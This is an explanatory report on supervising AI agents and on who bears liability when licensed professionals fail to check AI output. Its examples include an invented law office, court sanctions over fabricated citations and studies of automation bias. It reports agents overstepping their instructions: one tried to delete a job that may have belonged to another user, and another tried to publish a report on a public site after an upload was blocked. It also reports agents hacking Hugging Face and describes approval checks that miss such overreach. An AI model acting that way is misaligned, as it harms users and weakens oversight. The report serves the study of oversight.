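Agents sometimes pick the wrong target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example adapted from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it searched a shared computing system, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. In the invented office, the equivalent would be guessing which of two clients called Harris was meant.

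Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how the office sets up the agent. An email held in the outbox until the next morning can still be stopped, but the delay helps only if the lawyer checks the outbox before the email is sent.

### Work that the agent left out

A lawyer may still find a clause that a decision aid overlooked because she has the document to read, but when an agent does the whole job, the result may contain no sign that anything is missing. In the first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

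*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes testing whether monitoring software can find such choices, including assumptions the agent made without telling the user. The lawyer would especially want to know if the agent assumed that the lease had no amendments.

People also miss faults when the available checks pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the automatic checks did not detect the hidden defects in the agent's code. The 36 participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 defects.

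Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of lawyers, knowing leases well will help a supervisor more than knowing the software well.

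### More requests than anyone can read

If the lawyer in the invented office spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 files a month, she needs about 167 hours. That is roughly a full-time job, with no time left for calls, meetings or other clients, and it covers only the finished summaries. If the agent also asked permission before each of its 20 steps on each file, she would receive 20,000 requests. At 30 seconds each, these would take another 167 hours.

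Programmers already face this problem, and most of the available data come from them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

The same post describes a more worrying experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

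Many users stop approving individual actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. But the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many problems they missed.

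Repeated approval is also weak evidence that someone trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

These results may not apply directly to lawyers or doctors. Programmers can often test their code and restore an earlier version, so they may reasonably take more risks with an agent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also collected the data itself and published the experiment to support a change that made automated approval the default. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how the company has let outside researchers study some of its usage data, but the approval figures come from Anthropic itself.

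*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. Some cases involved both. Because the study started from failures, it can't show how often approval prevents them.

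### Limiting what the agent may do

Since nobody can check everything afterwards, many proposals concentrate on what the agent can do in the first place. The invented office could let its agent:

- read only the file of the client whose lease it is summarising
- save drafts but not alter the original documents
- propose diary entries but not confirm them
- prepare emails but not send them

These limits work even when the lawyer is tired. An agent that cannot open other clients' files cannot put their rents in the wrong summary. But the limits don't prevent mistakes in permitted work, so an agent restricted to the right file can still read the wrong date from it.

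Limits can also leave gaps. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that went beyond their instructions without breaking any permission rule. According to the study, agents also look for another route when a user refuses a request. In one case Anthropic reports, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check stopped it. The office should therefore remove the email button and also block every other route by which client documents could leave, including web uploads.

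A permission may also suit one file but not the next. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents that identified this problem. For example, a rule that lets the agent email any existing client seems safe, but it would also let the agent email a client who is the landlord in another client's dispute.

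### Approval at the steps that matter

The office can reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse. If the agent asks only before it confirms a diary entry and before it sends an email, the lawyer receives 2,000 requests a month instead of 20,000. She still needs enough information to judge each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that technical users can assess a raw computer command, but other people typically can't. A lawyer could do more with a request like this:

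> Send email giving 30 June as the renewal deadline. Source: lease, clause 14. Amendments in the file: 1. Amendments opened: 0.

She can refuse that in a few seconds. But if the counts match, she still has to open the documents to check that the date is right. Having fewer approval points saves her from thousands of pointless interruptions, but it barely reduces the 167 hours she needs for proper review.

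Supervisors can also approve the agent's plan before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they look at plans more closely. They may also have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, not because they had found a mistake. A good plan doesn't ensure good work, either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. In the invented office, a plan to "read the lease and all amendments" would look perfect even if the agent then missed an amendment.

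Software can take over some approvals, as it does in Claude Code. Anthropic tested an earlier version of this automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says the system should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The system is designed to stop dangerous actions, such as deleting data or leaking secrets. Such a check would probably let through an email that gives a tenant the wrong renewal date, because it is an ordinary email to the right person.

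### Logs that nobody reads

An action log lists each document the agent opened, each entry it made and each message it sent. If a law office learns in September that its agent has been skipping amendments since June, the lawyer can use the log to identify the affected clients while some still have time to renew. Without the log, the lawyer would have to reopen every file.

A log helps with supervision only if someone reads it. At 20 steps per file, the hypothetical agent would add 20,000 entries a month, and the lawyer has no more time to read these than to handle 20,000 requests. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people considered detailed records of an agent's steps long and repetitive, while summaries could hide the errors. They warn that describing an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

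Even someone who reads the agent's log may be misled by it. In the first study, one participant read that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, but the basket contained only two. In the second study, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These percentages are rough because the study had only 12 participants and the tasks differed between displays. Still, several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

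The invented office could make its log more useful by taking the entries from the filing system and the email server instead of relying on the agent's account of its own work. It could also have software search the log for specific problems, such as files where the agent opened fewer amendments than the folder contains. That search would have found the lease with the 31 March deadline without anyone reading 20,000 lines, although it would miss an amendment saved in the wrong folder. The office would then need to assign someone to check the results each day, with the authority to hold the emails until she has done so.

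## What has happened when licensees did not check, and who was held responsible?

Most published examples involve lawyers who filed court papers citing cases or rules that AI had invented. Courts have usually penalised the lawyers who signed or approved the papers, even when someone else used the software. Other professions have fewer public examples, partly because a judge can look up a citation in minutes, while nobody routinely checks diagnoses or insurance claims in this way.

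### Mata v. Avianca

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023, though eDiscovery Today (2025) points to a ruling eight days earlier on a litigant without a lawyer. In *Mata*, a passenger was suing an airline over an injury, and one of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists ten invented cases in *Mata*. The lawyer who did the research was not admitted to that court, so a colleague signed the papers, but he did not read the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, both men stood by them.

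The judge fined both lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company, he found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. The colleague who signed the filing was fined even though he had never used ChatGPT for the case.

### Ayinde

The claimant in *Ayinde* was challenging the London borough of Haringey over housing. A pupil barrister, in the last stage of her training, drafted and signed the legal grounds for the law centre representing him. Five of the cases she cited did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked about them, the law centre's solicitors called the problem "cosmetic errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). In May 2025 the judge referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, the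 expense their conduct had caused. The judge could not determine whether AI had produced the citations.

A more senior court took up the case the following month, together with one in which a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The barrister said she might have run internet searches without realising that the results included AI summaries, according to the New Law Journal. The court did not accept this and concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used generative AI and denied it. Either could have justified proceedings for contempt of court, but the judges decided against them, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. They found no fault with the law centre's paralegal.

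The court also set out a rule for supervisors. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research must check it against an authoritative source, just as she is responsible when she relies on a trainee's work. A year later, another English judge applied that rule to a large commercial firm.

### Cork v Smith

The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) shows in unusual detail how a review failed, because the law firm, Pinsent Masons, gave the judge 59 pages of conversation between a junior solicitor and an AI program. The firm had applied to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a successor, and the judge asked what power the court had to release the practitioner from liability for his work as a liquidator. The junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to the program, which the firm was piloting. It produced text for rule 12.37(5) that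 gave the court this power, but the real rule is about who may apply.

Lawyer A emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed. On 30 March 2026, Lawyer A sent a draft letter to her and the partner in charge. The partner took the quotation at face value and replied that the documents looked "good to go". An hour later, the senior associate approved the letter after a cursory review, because the partner had already looked at it.

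The program's answers had repeatedly included warnings to compare the wording with the government's legislation website. The last warning, at 2.42pm, described this as a few minutes' work. Lawyer A sent the letter at 2.51pm, having removed the quotation marks but left the words in italics after "provides as follows".

The judge looked up the rule, found that the words were not in it, and asked for an explanation. Lawyer A told the senior associate that the passage had been a summary. She replied that the letter should say so and apologise. Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which wrote a justification using other parts of the rule. The senior associate approved this second letter without showing it to the partner. The judge could not accept the explanation.

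In May 2026 the judge publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate. The firm had already reported itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge did not name the junior, Lawyer A, who had given no evidence, but asked the SRA to examine whether Lawyer A had honestly believed what the letters said. The judge accepted that the two supervisors had not known about the AI and had not meant to mislead anyone, but they were still accountable for the work and should have checked the rule. A frank explanation and an apology in the second letter might have ended the matter, apart from the costs.

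Pinsent Masons' policy already required a qualified person to check all AI-assisted work for clients. Two qualified people approved the first letter without opening the rule. In that respect their review was nominal, although the firm could have produced two written approvals as evidence of it.

### Supervisors in American cases

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, penalised two immigration lawyers at a California firm. Their briefs cited several cases that did not exist and grossly misrepresented real ones. The lawyers blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI could be responsible. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the lawyers eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission, and that they themselves had filed the briefs without checking the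 citations.

Varona (2026), in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*, reported that the Ninth Circuit called two lawyers' failure to vet citations from unlicensed brief writers an "extraordinary confession". The court fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended both from practising before it for six months, and ordered them to disclose any use of AI in their filings for two years. The firm's policy against using AI in this way did not protect the lawyers, who never checked whether anyone followed it.

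The judge in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), applying California's conduct rules, said that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand every pleading and check its citations. A firm that only writes a policy and trusts its staff would not meet that standard.

Courts sometimes consider how much chance a lawyer had to check a filing. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over invented citations but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

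Clients can suffer more than their lawyers. In *Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He kept filing false citations after the court warned him, so the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a decision on the merits. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

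### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database that lists *Mata*. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI. *From Process to Evidence* gives a slightly higher total. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712.

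Only some of the 2,184 entries involve sanctioned lawyers. By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the American entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 record a professional sanction, and some entries record only a warning. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by October.

To find how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, researchers would need this calculation:

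error rate = AI-assisted filings with invented material ÷ all AI-assisted filings

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents American lawyers file. If they filed 100,000 in 2025, the 207 decisions from that year would be about 0.2% of them. If they filed 5 million, the figure would be about 0.004%. The growth in cases also doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful. If they used AI ten times as often and made half as many errors per filing, the number of bad filings would still rise fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting bad filings.

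The first number is also incomplete, because the database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem. It omits fake cases that both the opposing lawyers and the judges missed. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer who had copied two nonexistent cases from someone else's brief. The court was also concerned that the opposing lawyers had not noticed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

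Invented citations are also among the easiest errors to prove. A commentary on Mondaq argues that firms may face a larger long-term risk from advice that loses its caveats over several rounds of AI redrafting. A tenant who gets a wrong renewal date from the hypothetical law office might never learn that an agent produced it. Even if he sued, the office would probably settle before a judge wrote about the error.

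### Carelessness or automation bias?

These cases show that nobody checked, but seldom show why. A lawyer might cite an invented case in a filing because she trusts the software too much, has no time, expects a colleague to check it, or doesn't much care, and the filing would look the same whatever the reason.

To separate these causes, we would need to know whether the lawyer would have checked the same passage if it had come from a paralegal, and no court record shows that. If she would have, accepting it from the software would suggest automation bias; if not, the problem is broader. The supervisors in *Cork v Smith* can't have trusted the rule because a machine had produced it, since they thought a colleague had found it. The senior associate had previously looked for the power without success, and she deferred to that colleague as someone might defer to software.

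Automation bias is a more likely explanation for Lawyer A's conduct, because Lawyer A relied on the program through dozens of exchanges. But Lawyer A also ignored explicit warnings in the program's answers. The judge considered a "misguided faith in the AI", a serious lack of care and possible dishonesty, but made no final finding. Someone without automation bias who only wanted to finish the letter might have acted in much the same way.

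Sometimes the record rules out the explanation that a lawyer gave the output too much weight. In *LiveVideo*, another New York case, a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*.

Judges can sound as if they are diagnosing automation bias when they are not. Steptoe reported that a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* for "blindly relying on technology" after both sides filed invented citations. That phrase could describe automation bias, but it could equally describe haste or indifference. The lawyers' own explanations are also weak evidence, because after two years of publicity about false citations, saying they trusted the tool may sound better to a disciplinary panel than admitting they didn't bother to check.

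The reason a lawyer failed to check often makes little difference to discipline. The State Bar of California's *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026) says that being unaware of the risk does not relieve lawyers of responsibility for accuracy. The reason matters more to an office trying to prevent a repeat, because more time would help a lawyer who had one hour to check 60 citations but not one who had a week and still didn't open the cases.

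### Cigna's medical directors

The best-known allegation that health insurance doctors signed denials without really reviewing them concerns Cigna, an American insurer. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) described a program called PxDx that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for. When they didn't match, the program sent the claim to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, to sign the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

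According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One minute per request would have taken more than 5,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, involved no AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster. The review took place after treatment, so it did not stop patients from receiving care, but some had to pay for it themselves.

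A patient's history can justify an unexpected test in ways the billing code doesn't show, and a doctor who never opens the file can't find that justification. If the program only matched codes, a doctor might have added little by studying each claim, but then it is hard to see what her signature was for. The speed of the reviews alone doesn't show how many denials were wrong, and neither would the number of successful appeals, because few patients appeal.

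Patients filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed.

### The objection that reviewers take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The person closest to the failure becomes a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame and so protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight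 447, where operators and pilots working with confusing automated systems received much of the blame.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Htin sees her distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that rarely requires intervention. He also describes social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

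In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight they require. Requiring a human reviewer can therefore make a poor system look acceptable and shift responsibility away from the agency that bought it. Green proposes requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

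This objection is stronger for AI agents. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents often do too much work too quickly for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Even experienced specialists often followed the wrong medical advice in the experiments, so making reviewers liable for every error they miss would punish some who were trying hard.

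However, the citation cases are poor examples of the problem. Opening rule 12.37(5) would have taken a few minutes, and the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* could have looked up each case they cited. But the employer of the lawyer in the invented office may give her more leases than she can properly check in her working hours.

### The reply

The usual reason for holding the licensee responsible is that she chose the system. If the lawyer owns the invented office, she decides to use the agent, sets the number of files and keeps the money it saves. She can also buy a better system, accept fewer clients or refuse to sign. The tenant can do none of these things, and he is paying for a professional's judgement. If the lawyer could avoid liability by blaming the software, the tenant would bear the loss from a decision that made her money.

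The security researcher Bruce Schneier similarly argued in June 2026 that if a company is liable for mistakes by the writers it employs, it should be liable when AI does the writing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Otherwise, he said, employers would have a reason to replace lawyers and doctors with software that also relieved them of responsibility.

Current law mostly supports this position. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong answer it gave.

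The reply is strongest against owners and managers. A salaried lawyer may not have chosen the agent, may receive none of the savings, and may lose her job if she refuses to sign. A medical director whose employer expects hundreds of decisions a day has the same problem. Their licences still oblige them to refuse, and the people they serve need them to take that duty seriously, but punishing only them would leave their replacements with the same workload. In *Ayinde*, the judges said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent misuse, and that future courts could ask whether they had.

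### Proposals to divide responsibility

Htin would divide the duty of care between the organisation that uses an AI system and the company that develops it. He starts from a common test of negligence, the *Learned Hand formula*. Someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

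By this test, skipping the $50 check in the invented office would be negligent if 2% of files are wrong, because the check would save the client $75 on average. If only 1% are wrong, the check would save $37.50 on average, so skipping it would not be negligent.

Htin objects to using the formula as it stands because courts often can't put a figure on the burden. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns that doctors can't see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify the patterns by eye. He therefore proposes three more concrete duties.

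The organisation using the system would have to design the work around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a risk score. Staff would need to practise handling the system's failures as well as its normal operation. Putting a person in the process without these measures would count as negligence, especially for high-risk uses.

The developer would have to show that its product is robust enough for people to oversee. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it proved it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help injured people who cannot examine the system's inner workings. However, a developer could keep excellent records of its risk management and still sell an agent that misses amendments.

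Both would have to monitor the system after release, and organisations using it would report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Developers would have to fix known problems. If the reports also recorded how much the system was used, they could begin to provide the usage figures needed to calculate error rates.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a narrower measure, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply to people or companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

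Under this bill, users and developers share responsibility, but only for hacking. It might apply if the invented office's agent broke into a landlord's computer to find a lease, but it would not help a tenant whose summary gave the wrong deadline.

An earlier proposal, the AI LEAD Act, could reach further. Hawley introduced it with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, and it would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product-liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The tenant might then have a claim against the developer, but he would probably still have to show that the agent was defective. An agent that is right 98% of the time and comes with a clear warning to check its work might not count as defective.

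Some courts have allowed product-liability claims over AI to proceed, but it is uncertain how far existing law will apply. Experts on a panel reported by Keith (2026), in *Panel*, said liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model or when no person intended the harmful act.

### What vendors' contracts do

Contracts, however, often shift responsibility to the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term settles liability between the provider and the law office. It would not normally stop the tenant from suing the office, or bind him if he sued the provider, since he never agreed to it.

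The provider can reasonably defend the term. It doesn't know whether a customer is using the model to summarise a lease or plan a birthday party, and it can't inspect the files or supervise the staff. If it were liable for every professional mistake, it would raise its prices or refuse to serve lawyers. The customer knows the stakes and can decide how much checking the work needs.

That argument is weaker for faults that the customer can't fix. Suppose the vendor of the invented office's agent could add a reliable check for unopened amendments. The check would cost $15,000 a month and prevent ten material errors that would otherwise reach clients.

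| Who benefits from the check | Monthly saving |
|---|---|
| Clients, at $5,000 per error | $50,000 |
| The law office, at $1,000 per error | $10,000 |
| The vendor, if the contract makes the office solely responsible | $0 |

The check is clearly worth having, but neither the office nor the vendor would save enough from it to cover its cost. The office would have a reason to buy the check or change vendors if it had to compensate its clients in full. If the vendor shared the liability, it would have a reason to build the check and could spread the cost over all its customers. Htin relies on a similar principle, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

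The vendor can disclaim responsibility for the missing amendment in its standard terms, but California forbids a lawyer to limit her liability for future malpractice in a contract with a client, including her engagement letter. Before she buys the agent, she can try to negotiate the terms, confirm that her malpractice insurance covers its work, and insist on access to the logs she would need to trace an error. A small office may have little bargaining power. Its remaining protection is then to give the agent less work or check more of it.

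## Can training reduce over-reliance?

A law office that wants its lawyers to catch more of an agent's errors can teach them how the agent works and where it fails, let them practise on files in which it has failed, or have them keep summarising some leases without it. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That seems right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but some training has reduced particular errors in simulators.

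### Teaching how the system works and fails

Having a chatbot raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in research led by the computer scientist Qazi. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the abstract of a talk by Qazi, wrongly attributes this gain to a course in AI literacy.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial, published in *Nature Health*, that trained 60 physicians in Pakistan and then randomly assigned them to use their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and the others 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups had taken the course, so training alone can't explain the gap. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and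 Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists access to ChatGPT-4o as the only intervention. It also shows that the score measured more than diagnostic accuracy, since physicians earned points for supporting evidence and next steps as well as for the diagnosis.

The course in Pakistan may still have helped the physicians use GPT-4o well. Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit when they gave American physicians GPT-4, but the course may not explain the difference in results. The trials used different models and different doctors, and the American physicians without AI already scored 74%, which left much less room for improvement.

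The course also did not teach physicians to use the software to its full potential. GPT-4o working alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. Teaching physicians to recognise such cases would be valuable, but this trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training did so.

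The later Lahore trial with planted errors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, can't show whether training reduces over-reliance either, because it admitted only physicians who had completed the course. Flawed advice lowered their scores by 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 25, the course prevented an 11-point loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it made no difference.

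An older experiment assigned the training at random. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 144 students who worked in a simplified flight simulator, alone or in pairs. Software announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the software could fail and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

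| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the software against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make errors of omission and commission | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the two errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those told only that they could check. They also did better than students ordered to check. The order alone made no reliable difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second person.

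This was a real improvement, but even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Training had no effect on errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One reason may be that people remember the lesson when they see a wrong instruction, but have nothing to remind them when an instruction is missing. In the invented law office, a lawyer might remember to be careful when she sees a renewal date in a summary, but nothing would remind her to look for an amendment if the agent failed to flag the lease.

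What people are taught may matter too. Skitka's students learned about the mistakes that people make with software. In the earlier experiment by Dzindolet and others, participants heard why the software might fail, and they trusted it more. A general belief that software makes mistakes isn't enough protection. In another of Skitka's experiments, participants thought the software's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong ones.

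Skitka tested the students right after training, so the results don't show how long its effects last. Checking was also much easier for the students, who only had to glance at another part of the screen, than it is for a lawyer, who has to open a lease and read it.

### Practising on the system's failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures works better than hearing about them. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent readings. They had already spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand.

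All the students then practised with the aid, after a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. It worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes on what they had missed.

The test that followed lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, which gave the students time to become less vigilant. It then missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

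| | Had experienced missed alarms | Had only heard the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when there was no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to respond in time to the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to respond in time to the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

A warning alone did little to prevent the first missed fault, but after a single real failure the second group did almost as well as the first. Practice therefore seems to let people learn from a failure before it can hurt anyone. This would be especially useful in the invented office, where a missed amendment can go unnoticed far longer than a fault in the simulator.

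The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Both groups had checked about 60% of the readings relevant to earlier diagnoses. Students had learned from missed alarms to watch for faults between alarms, but not to question the aid's diagnosis when an alarm sounded.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in 2006, that produced the opposite pattern. During training, the aid raised its alarms correctly but gave some false diagnoses. Students who had experienced these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when there was no alarm. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail.

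It is sensible to trust software more on the tasks it does better, but this means a lawyer who practises catching only missed amendments may still trust a wrong diary entry. Her practice files should include each kind of mistake the agent can make.

More checking doesn't always prevent the error, either. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in 2008, about 20% had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, while the rest had skipped some. Practice in opening the amendment should help a lawyer with the more common problem of skipped information, but she also needs practice in deciding what to do when the amendment and the summary disagree.

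These experiments were small and used students, and the 2008 test took place on the same day as the training. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people's extra care after a visible failure seemed to fade after one correct task, though this is based on very few cases. No one seems to have published a repeat of the spacecraft experiments with a language model or an AI agent. The closest is an experiment by Beck and colleagues, which involved no training and found that early errors didn't make people more careful later.

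Neither Skitka's training experiment nor the 2008 spacecraft experiment reported whether training made people reject more correct advice. An office should measure this, because a lawyer who learns to distrust every summary could introduce errors into correct ones.

### Keeping up the skill of working unaided

A supervisor who no longer does the work herself may become worse at judging it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

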